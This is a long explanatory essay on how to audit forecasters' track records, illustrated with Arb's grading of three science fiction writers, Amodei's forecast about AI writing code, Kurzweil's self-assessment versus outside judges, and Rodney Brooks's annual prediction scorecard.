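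A track record that started in 2003 would still contain some trace of the earlier belief. Garfinkel quotes a 2005 post in which Yudkowsky still seemed to think that a very small team could build a general AI. But the quoted passage gives no date for this, so it would be much harder to grade.

### Arb's audit of three science fiction writers

Later that month Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), a summary of a much broader collection. He had asked the consultancy Arb Research to examine the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He remembered people talking about the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase online and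 took the names that came up.

This was a good but imperfect way to avoid choosing writers because their predictions had come true. Karnofsky looked briefly at what the three had predicted before settling on them. Also, a writer whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to remain one of the Big Three.

Arb gathered all the writers' non-fiction (books, essays and interviews) that it could find in digital form. This came to 475 files, about a third of the total. The sample was not random and probably over-represents popular pieces that publishers kept in print. Arb then searched the files for wording typical of predictions, went through them by hand, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology.

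For each prediction, Arb and its contractors recorded whether it had turned out right, wrong, or ambiguous, which included near misses. They separated claims about what technology could do from claims about its effects on the economy or culture. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to base it on. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, which means those horizons are partly Arb's guess.

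The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. The hit rates exclude ambiguous cases, except in the column that counts them as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate if ambiguous counts as wrong | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
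| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition being planned. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's in between. Gavin Leech, who worked on the audit, sums up the results in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) as not great but not terrible.

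The table covers 458 predictions, 71% of them Clarke's, so a combined hit rate would mostly reflect his accuracy. Only 25 of the 458 were difficult, had a definite date and concerned what technology could do. Even a very wide search may therefore find few of the forecasts an auditor most wants.

#### What a wide search brings in

Arb's search also picked up text that was hardly a prediction. Luu found a passage that asked whether computers would make professional sport too predictable, and whether the public would lose interest. Arb had marked it "unambiguously right", although it consisted mostly of questions. Another passage with the same mark said only that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu would have left both out, because no outcome could have proved them wrong.

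A commenter in *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* points out that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain, yet his stricter rule excludes any prediction that something "may" happen. On reflection, the commenter still found the rule reasonable, since a "may" adds little to a track record. A sensible compromise is to log such statements as ungradable, which keeps them out of the hit rate but lets readers see how often the person hedged.

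Arb published its data and offered readers $5 for each cell it changed because of a mistake they found. The payment gives critics a reason to check individual entries, which helps correct some of the errors that come from working through so much text so quickly.

### Extraction with language models

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for every prominent forecaster would be a lot of work. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of Sage tested whether language models could do part of it. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024, a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded, and asked them to extract the predictions about technology.

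In repeated runs on the same article, GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The other model, o1, varied less, finding between 12 and 17.

In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same grade as Arb, so it reproduced only half of Arb's entries. The four it missed were about falling fertility, policies to discourage births, a space station and a return to the Moon. Spicer suspects that the model did not classify the two about births as technology and merged the two about space with similar predictions.

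The model found nothing that Arb had overlooked. But these figures measure agreement with Arb, not accuracy, and Arb's own grades contain mistakes. Spicer also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so agreement might be lower on a new text. With only 14 predictions, one more match would have raised the share found from 71% to 79%.

Another test, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, used OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of forecasts about AI. o3-mini's knowledge ended in October 2023, so the test covered only the forecasts for 2022 and 2023. The program split the text into short chunks, keeping paragraphs whole, and went through it twice. Spicer, by contrast, chose not to split his article, because he wanted the model to see as much context as possible.

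Newer models will probably miss fewer forecasts, but an auditor who uses one should still read a sample of the texts by hand and report how many the model missed or invented. Faster extraction would also leave most of the work to be done. According to Spicer, collecting the texts took five of Arb's eight person-weeks, and he did not try to automate that step.

### Copies, context, repeats and revisions

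Forecasters can change a published forecast, so an auditor needs a dated copy of the original. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When that did not happen, Luu writes, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and he later denied ever having made predictions. A reader with only the later edition would not know that Ehrlich had missed an earlier deadline.

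Web pages change even more easily. Supporters of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often claim that 86% of his predictions were correct. When Luu checked an article making this claim, he used a copy of the Wikipedia list it cited, archived around the time the article came out. He graded 4 of 59 predictions as correct, or 7%. The article had counted 147 predictions, so the two figures differ partly because they cover different statements. Readers need the archived copy to work out how much of the gap comes from the difference in statements and how much from stricter grading.

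The auditor should save the surrounding passage as well as the quotation. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than 50 years. The lines before this describe a couple whose elderly aunt has moved to the Moon for her health, so he meant travel for ordinary people, which had not arrived by 1999. Arb marked the prediction wrong. Without the context, that judgment looks absurd, because the first satellite went up in 1957 and people walked on the Moon in 1969.

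An auditor needs a rule for counting repeated forecasts. Suppose someone says every January for five years that driverless taxis will arrive in their city that year, and in the fifth year they do. The record is one correct forecast out of five if the auditor counts every statement, or one out of one if the auditor keeps only the latest. Counting every statement is fairer, because each one set a new deadline that people could have acted on. But if the same person repeats a forecast in ten interviews without changing the claim or the deadline, the auditor should enter it once and list the ten occasions.

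Keenable likewise treats each public commitment with its own wording or deadline as a separate entry. For example, it lists two statements that John Zimmer of the ride-hailing company Lyft made in 2016. He expected most Lyft rides to be in self-driving cars by 2021, and private car ownership to nearly end by 2025. The second claim probably depended on the first, so they are not independent tests of his judgement. An auditor can keep both and mark them as related.

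A retracted forecast should stay on the record. The auditor can note the retraction date beside the original and enter any replacement as a new forecast. The date shows whether the forecaster withdrew the claim early enough for listeners to change their plans, such as two years before its deadline, or only admitted a mistake after the deadline had passed.

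## Turning a public remark into a claim that can be graded

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Over the following year he called the forecast "absolutely true", others called it a failure, and one sceptic who had planned to mock it decided that it was nearly right. They disagreed at least as much about what Amodei had predicted as about what AI was doing. To avoid this kind of argument, an auditor writes resolution criteria for each remark, preferably before looking up what happened.

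### The full quotation

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the host asked about jobs, and whether AI would let people do more or leave them sitting on the sofa. Amodei turned to programming, where he saw the fastest progress. He said that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

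He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they had to do these tasks. But he expected AI to eventually take over those tasks too, and the same to happen in every industry.

An auditor can draw four entries from this answer. The 90% claim is a forecast with a deadline. The claim about "essentially all" code also has a deadline, but Amodei hedged it with "may". His claim about productivity applies only while programmers still have work that AI does badly. The claim about every industry has no deadline.

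Much of this disappeared within days. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote in *Fortune* that AI would be writing 90% "of all the code produced" in three to six months, and a photo caption had it writing all code a year later. Amodei had said "the code", which is vaguer, and the caption dropped his "may". An auditor who worked from the article would grade a bolder forecast than Amodei made.

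### Scope, measure, threshold and deadline

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs in general, so he may have meant all code. But he introduced the figure with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. Both readings are fair, because an attentive listener could have come away with either. That October, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and chose the reading about Anthropic because it was more charitable.

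The measure is just as ambiguous. "The code" could include scripts that engineers run once and throw away, or only the code they merge into a codebase that colleagues share or customers use. Suppose a team merges 100 lines in a day, half of them written by AI, and AI also writes 400 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged lines but 90% of all the lines.

Greenblatt wrote down which code he was counting. He included code from the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they add to the company's repositories. He left out code that AI models generate during their own training. He also counted work that nobody would have bothered with before AI, such as extra web pages for viewing experiment results, as long as an employee might plausibly have written it. Any of these choices could change the percentage a lot.

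The threshold for the main claim is 90%, though the auditor still has to pick a period over which to average. The auditor also needs a number for "essentially all". A threshold of 99% seems natural, and 95% generous. The "three to six months" deadline falls between 10 June and 10 September 2025. Amodei allowed for the later date, so the auditor should use that one.

A finished criterion might read: "In the 30 days to 10 September 2025, AI wrote at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merged, by the company's own count." Ideally, someone other than the forecaster would apply it.

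The auditor should write a separate criterion for each of the other fair readings, grade the prediction under each one, and report all the results. An auditor who reports only the strictest or only the loosest reading has in effect chosen whether the forecaster fails or passes.

A forecaster's later reading of his own forecast is not necessarily a fair one. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that his March 2025 forecast had come true "at least at some places". A single start-up whose founder has AI write all the code would satisfy that version. It could hardly have failed, and nobody who heard it in March 2025 would have thought it worth reporting.

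### Putting a number on "likely"

Amodei gave no probability for his forecast about code, so an auditor has only his "I think" and "may" to judge how confident he was. In the same conversation, he gave "maybe 70 or 80 percent" for a much broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about four years.

Sherman Kent, a historian who became a senior CIA analyst, learned in 1951 how differently people interpret such words. His office had issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

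Kent proposed a remedy in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay that gave fixed values to common expressions. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. He treated "likely" and "we believe" as equivalent to "probable", which had a margin of about 12 points. He grouped "could", "may" and "might" with "possible" and gave them no number, because he reserved them for things that might happen but whose odds analysts could not estimate.

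A scale like this defines what writers should mean by each phrase, but readers may still interpret the phrases differently. For *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to assign probabilities to common phrases. Most answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%, the same spread as among Kent's colleagues. Someone who calls mass unemployment a real possibility can therefore claim foresight if it happens and, if it doesn't, point out that they never called it likely.

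"I think we'll be there" is closest to Kent's "we believe", which would put Amodei between 63% and 87%. Greenblatt got a similar figure by supposing that Amodei's middle estimate was four and a half months, halfway between three and six, and inferring a chance of around 65% that it would happen within six. Both numbers are guesses about what Amodei believed. An auditor who uses one should label it as their own estimate, apply the same scale to every forecaster, and check whether the verdict on the forecaster's record changes between the top and bottom of the range.

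The "may" in the twelve-month claim makes it ungradable on any scale. "We may be in a world" would have been defensible whether AI was writing all the code by March 2026 or none of it. The claim belongs in the log as ungradable, along with a record of whether the event happened, because many people heard the claim as a forecast.

Official documents can be as hard to grade as spoken remarks. Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covers the amended prospectus that Anthropic published that November, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company wrote that it could imminently reach its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Because the company wrote "could", no date would prove the statement wrong, even though "imminently" suggests a deadline. An auditor would at least have a definition to work with, which most remarks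 don't provide.

"We expect" is better, since it commits the speaker to the event being more likely than not. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude's code was roughly as good as human-written code at the company and that "we expect it to be strictly better within the year". The date is ambiguous, since "within the year" might mean by the end of December 2026 or by June 2027. The measure is also weak, because Anthropic reported that its own staff did not fully agree about the quality of the code at the time.

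### Goals, warnings and conditions

Some statements about the future are not plain forecasts, and grading them as if they were produces false hits and false misses.

A goal is what someone will try to do. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the United States to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and the country succeeded in July 1969. An auditor can record that the country met the goal, but not that Kennedy forecast the landing correctly, because he had not said how likely it was. Words such as "aim", "target" and "plan" usually mark a goal. But if an executive tells customers that a product "will" arrive in June, that counts as a forecast because customers are entitled to rely on it, even if the staff privately regard June as a target.

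Goals belong in a separate list, with a note of whether the speaker met them. They show whether an organisation delivers, which is useful to know but isn't the same as foresight. A prediction can also be partly a goal. Amodei runs Anthropic, so if his prediction is read as being about his own company, he had some control over the outcome. Greenblatt points out that employees there may use AI as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it and to test the company's product, which would raise AI's share of the code. A correct prediction about Anthropic would therefore be weaker evidence of Amodei's judgement than a correct prediction about the whole industry.

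Warnings raise a different difficulty because people may act on them. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because a lot of old software stored the year as two digits. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. The warning shouldn't be graded as a simple miss, because the testable claim was that serious failures would follow if nobody repaired the software.

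The repairs also do not prove that the warning was right. An auditor can test it by looking at places where people ignored it. Critics often point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which did much less and also had few serious problems. That suggests some of the warnings overstated the danger, although those countries also benefited from software that others had fixed. Where no such comparison exists, the auditor should record that the warning cannot be judged. The speaker must also have named the preventive action in advance, because otherwise any failed prediction of disaster could pass as a warning that worked. Amodei's forecast does not qualify as such a warning, since nothing suggests that programmers heard it and decided to use less AI.

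A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. In the same June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and this could be verified. If those conditions are never met, the auditor should mark the forecast void, counting it as neither a hit nor a miss and leaving it out of the number of resolved forecasts. If they are met, it becomes an ordinary forecast about Anthropic's conduct.

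Amodei's forecast about productivity was conditional on programmers still doing things that AI does badly. That has been true so far, so the forecast can be graded. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model as they would have without AI. The company thought the real gain was somewhat smaller, but the poll is still reasonable evidence that the forecast was right, at least at Anthropic.

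Some predictions follow so directly from their stated condition that only the condition can be tested. In an essay, Anthropic wrote that "if this trend holds", AI could manage tasks that take a skilled person days within 2026. The trend came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. That length had been doubling about every four months and had reached 12 hours by early 2026. Two more doublings would give 48 hours, or six working days, by about November. Only the trend itself could turn out false, so an auditor should record the forecast as "the trend will hold until the end of 2026". Anthropic gave no probability for that, though it wrote later in the essay that it did not think the trend was likely to stall.

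### The grades for Amodei's forecast

The table applies four readings of "the code" on three dates. The September 2025 column shows whether the 90% claim was true at its deadline. The March 2026 column shows whether AI was writing essentially all code, but this doesn't count toward Amodei's hit rate because he said only that it "may" happen. The last column shows whether the 90% claim had come true a year after its deadline.

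| Reading of "the code" | September 2025: 90%? | March 2026: essentially all? | September 2026: 90% by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | Very probably not; partial figures were far lower | Very probably not | No way to measure |
| All code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Unsettled; possibly close | Probably not; the company's figure in January was 70–90% | Yes |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | No; about 50% | No; "more than 80%" even in May | Yes, if the company's figure counts merged lines |
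| Code with any AI involvement | No way to measure | No way to measure | No way to measure, except at Anthropic, where it was close to all |

#### All code in the world

In early September 2025, a few days before the six months were up, two reporters at The Information asked Claude to grade its maker's forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These percentages are a chatbot's estimates rather than measurements.

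*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) has better evidence. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote about 30% of his company's code. A study in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a smaller share in other countries. The study covers only Python, and its data are older than its publication date. Still, the worldwide figure could have been 90% in September 2025 only if AI wrote a far larger share of code elsewhere than at Microsoft.

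Shares then rose quickly. According to TechSpot, Google reported 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. But most companies keep their code private, and those that publish a percentage do not all count the same thing, so nobody can say whether or when the world passed 90%.

The technology writer John Gruber put Amodei's forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he wrote that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI may well have been generating 90% or more of new lines. He gave no count, so his verdict is an informed impression and doesn't settle whether the forecast came true. More usefully, he pointed out that people were using AI to make programs that nobody would have written before, so AI's share of new lines doesn't show how much of programmers' work it replaced. If programmers write as much as ever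 and AI adds ten times that amount, AI's share is 91%, even though it has replaced none of their work.

#### Code at Anthropic

Amodei first defended the forecast in September 2025, when he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90% of the code" at Anthropic. Greenblatt objected that 70% is very different from 90%. The next month Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. News articles repeated the stronger claim.

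In October 2025, Greenblatt himself estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, with a minority of teams near 90%. He thought the overall share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if throwaway scripts counted, but that was hard to measure. He relied partly on private conversations with employees, so an outsider cannot repeat his work. But his 50% figure is believable because it fits between those Anthropic has since reported for Claude's share of merged code, which were in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026.

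In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. An auditor should prefer the spokesperson's range because Cherny's team used the tool more than most. On that range, AI was not yet writing essentially all of the code.

The figure for May shows how much a counting rule can matter near a threshold. Anthropic said the lines it did not credit to Claude included some that other software had generated automatically. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated nine and people wrote nine. Claude's share is 82% of all the lines, but 90% of those written by either Claude or a person. Whether the forecast had come true by May might therefore depend on whether the automatically generated lines are counted.

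The result was clearer by September 2026. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month. He adds that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If it means merged lines, the forecast had come true on that narrower reading, up to a year late. The wider reading, which includes scripts, had come true whatever "contribution" means, because every estimate so far has put Claude's share higher when scripts are counted. Nobody outside the company can establish when the wider reading came true, and so whether it was late.

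The undefined term also makes it risky to treat the May and September figures as a single trend. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the prospectus gave an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Either output rose enormously in one quarter, or the two figures measure different things.

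The larger number also supports Gruber's point. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as they did in 2024, their work would make up only about 2% of a total 45 times as large, so Claude could write 98% of the code without having taken over any of their old typing. The share is a fair test of what Amodei said, but a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced.

#### Any AI involvement

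The loosest reading counts code if AI helped with it in any way. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of a start-up that makes an AI data analyst, told The Information that he would not be surprised if AI had written or first drafted 90% of the code behind the visible parts of websites and apps. He thought the share was much lower for code that runs behind the scenes. Nobody keeps a record of which lines began as an AI suggestion, so his guess can't be checked.

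Anthropic is an exception, but only because the test is easy to pass there. By June 2026, an automated version of Claude read proposed changes to the company's code before engineers merged them. AI was therefore involved in nearly all of the code, including code that a person had typed entirely. Reviewing code is very different from "writing" it, so an auditor could reasonably leave this reading out of the final verdict.

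#### Amodei's other claims about programmers

Amodei told Patel that people had misunderstood him as saying that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. The transcript of the original forecast supports him, since he said in the same answer that programmers would still have work to do. But he also recalled predicting 90% of the "lines of code", a measure he had not specified, and said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, when it had been eleven.

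He then listed several claims that he regards as very different from one another. AI could write 90% of the code, or all of it. It could do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, or all of today's tasks. Finally, demand for software engineers could fall by 90%, which he said he thinks will happen. Each claim needs its own entry in the log and its own grade. The forecast about demand matters most to anyone choosing a career, but he gave no date for it in that list.

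## Deciding whether a forecast came true

Splitting Amodei's forecast into separate readings settled much of the argument about it, but the only count of Anthropic's code still came from Anthropic. Once an auditor has written criteria, they have to choose who applies them, what evidence the judges use, the date they judge by and which verdicts they can give. These choices can change a hit rate greatly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted 86% of his forecasts for 2009 as correct, while outside judges put the figure at under half.

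### Judges, evidence, dates and verdicts

Forecasters know what they meant and often know the subject better than anyone who might grade them, but they also want to have been right. A rival has the opposite bias. It is safer to have at least two people with no stake in the result grade the forecast separately and write down their reasons before they compare answers. Hiding the forecaster's name also helps, although it won't work for a remark as famous as Hinton's.

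The judges should use the data source named in the criteria, even if a better one has appeared since. They should report the better source's results separately. If the criteria name no source, public statistics are usually better evidence than a company's figures about itself, and both are better than anecdotes.

If a forecast is about 31 December 2025, the judges have to decide what was true on that day, but the figures may not come out until the following summer. The auditor can therefore accept evidence published until, say, the end of 2026, as long as it describes the world on 31 December 2025 and not events after that date.

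Most forecasts need only three verdicts: true, false and impossible to judge. Conditional forecasts also need "void", for when the condition never held. Many auditors add something like "partly true", which gives readers more information but also lets a generous judge avoid marking failed forecasts as false. Anyone who uses it should record which part came true, and decide on partial credit only when scoring.

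#### Measuring disagreement

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 forecasts. Each marks 70 true and 30 false, and they give the same verdict on 80. Two people who handed out those grades at random would still agree on about 58, because both would say "true" 49 times (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and "false" nine times (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

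A kappa of 0 means the judges agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. These two judges scored about halfway between.

Comparing the two judges' hit rates would not reveal their disagreement, since both rates are 70%. Of the 100 forecasts, both judges marked the same 60 as true and disagreed about 20. The hit rate is 60% if all the disputed forecasts count as false and 80% if they all count as true. An auditor should publish that range along with the final figure.

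When judges disagree about a case, they first need to find out why. If they disagree about a fact, one of them can look it up. If they have read the forecast differently, the auditor should go back to the criteria and grade each fair reading separately. A third judge can decide any cases still in dispute. The original grades should stay in the published record, because once the judges have discussed a case, their agreement shows only that one of them persuaded the other.

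### Ray Kurzweil on 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter describing life in 2009 and another describing 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a 2010 essay, he graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. "Essentially correct" meant he thought the forecast was only a year or two late. His supporters quote a figure of 86%, which counts the 127 forecasts in the first two groups as correct.

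Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an outside check of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and published it in 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the forecasts into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online. They could mark a statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say they could not decide. They made 531 judgements in total, about three per statement.

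The volunteers rated somewhat under half of the statements "true" or "weakly true" and about as many "false" or "weakly false". They were undecided about the rest. Armstrong thought this was a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead. He had reached a similar view in *Kurzweil's predictions: good accuracy, poor self-calibration*, a post based on a small sample he checked himself.

#### Why the two scores differ

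Late arrivals explain little of the gap. Without the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts, Kurzweil's own score would still be 78%.

Vague wording can cause much larger differences in grading. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A judge could call this true if the test is whether such products were on sale, but would call it false if the test is whether ordinary people wore them. Words like "commonly" and "routinely" appear throughout the book, so a consistently generous or strict reading affects many grades.

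The two audits also counted different things. Kurzweil's 86% is a share of 147 forecasts, while the volunteers' figure is a share of 531 judgements, so statements that more volunteers graded had more influence on the volunteers' figure. Splitting a sentence can change the score too. A judge might grade a sentence with one correct claim and two wrong ones as partially correct, but grading each claim separately would add one hit and two misses.

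Self-interest probably widened the gap, but nobody can tell by how much from these two scores. To find out, outside judges would have to grade the 147 forecasts as Kurzweil divided them, with access to his explanations. The volunteers were also imperfect judges, because they were readers of an internet forum who chose to take part and were trying to remember what had been common three years earlier.

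#### The forecasts for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Grades came from 34 volunteers, most of whom judged every statement. They marked 52% of the statements flatly false, and at most about a quarter of their judgements were favourable ("true" or "weakly true"). Kurzweil's 86% covers only his forecasts for 2009, so quoting it as his general record leaves out a much worse result.

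The volunteers graded the forecasts just after the pandemic had changed how people worked and studied. Armstrong told them to judge the world as it had been in 2019, so forecasts got no credit for the sudden shift to video calls.

With so many judges, he could also measure how far they disagreed about each statement. He numbered the five grades from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". Across the statements it averaged about 1, so judges typically differed from the average verdict by around one grade. They were unanimous on five statements, and called all five false. Most of these described a virtual reality so convincing that people would routinely meet, or have sex, inside it.

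The judges disagreed most about the forecast that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue" because computing would be everywhere. A judge thinking of a rich country's universities and one thinking of the world's schools could give opposite answers while agreeing on all the facts. The auditor would have to specify which students the forecast covers, since adding more judges would not resolve the ambiguity.

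### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He grades himself, but readers can check his verdicts because he has kept the original wording and publishes his reasons. In his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that his forecasts had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

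An outside judge might still have disagreed with some of Brooks's grades for his own forecasts. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts this as correct because of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, though he admits that he did not foresee them and was lucky with the date. But language models are themselves a product of deep learning, so on a strict reading the forecast had not yet come true.

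#### Forecasts that say "no earlier than"

Brooks labelled most of his forecasts NET, for "no earlier than". NET 2028 means that something will not happen before 2028. He predicted that a smaller number of things would happen "by" a given year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050.

Unlike a forecast with a "by" date, a "no earlier than" (NET) forecast can fail on any day before its date and comes true only when that date arrives. Slow development of the technology can't make it false. If one sceptic expects useful household robots in 2029 and another expects them in 2090, both can forecast "no earlier than 2028", and both forecasts will come true if there are no such robots before then.

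A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date can come true even if the date is too optimistic. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. His later review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, calls that date solid and also "probably wildly optimistic". He says much the same about his forecasts for people on Mars, which he expects to mark as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

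Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts still had some value, because other people were promising much faster progress in 2018. He remembers some of them taking great offence at his pessimism about electric cars. But an auditor should report them separately from his forecasts with a "by" date. Forecasts with both dates are the most informative, because they can be wrong if the event happens too early or too late. For example, Brooks forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

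#### "Driverless" and "flying car"

Two of Brooks's main terms changed meaning over eight years, including "self-driving car." He says the term originally meant a car that needed no driver, either on board or remote, and that people expected families to own such cars. Now it usually means a taxi service such as Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but its staff can give them instructions remotely, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

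A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but sometimes asked a human to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked junctions.

"Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. Companies now use it for electric aircraft with several rotors and no wheels. The chief executive of one such company told Brooks that it had sold six single-seat machines for $4 million each. Brooks had forecast that 2036 was the earliest year in which any US resident with enough money would be able to buy a flying car. That forecast may already have failed, ten years early, if these machines count, but it is still open if a flying car has to be able to drive on roads.

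In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but are not what companies had promised. He wants credit for his later dates in such cases. He is right in principle, since a forecast should keep the meaning its listeners would have given it at the time. But a forecaster who decides years later what it meant can always make a failed forecast look correct, so the auditor should look for definitions in texts from when the forecast was made.

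Brooks applies the principle unevenly. For his forecast about driverless taxis in 50 cities, he now counts services with remote helpers. This is generous to his critics, because if even the looser version has not happened, the strict one has not either. He does not use the looser definition for another forecast in the table, that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Under that definition, Waymo's service in San Francisco may well have already proved the forecast wrong.

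#### Seven forecasts settled early

In the summer of 2026, Brooks declared seven forecasts settled before their dates. He marked six "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts as correct and one "by" forecast as too optimistic.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's evidence | How safe the early verdict was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025; manufacturers cutting production | Almost certain |
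| A major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | No city has considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Very safe |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, aiming for ten in 2026 | Safe |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task | Probably safe |
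| A robot carries packages from a vehicle to inside the front door | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Probably safe |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space run more than once a week | By 2026 | Neither company in the business was flying | Almost certain miss |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | None to the space station in 2026; the next due in 2027 | Open to dispute |

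The electric car verdict is the easiest to accept. If electric cars' share of sales in the first half of 2026 matched their 2025 share, they would have to make up more than half of new car sales in the second half for the year to reach 30%. The taxi verdict is a little less certain, because a company could in theory expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027, though Brooks had seen no sign that Waymo would try.

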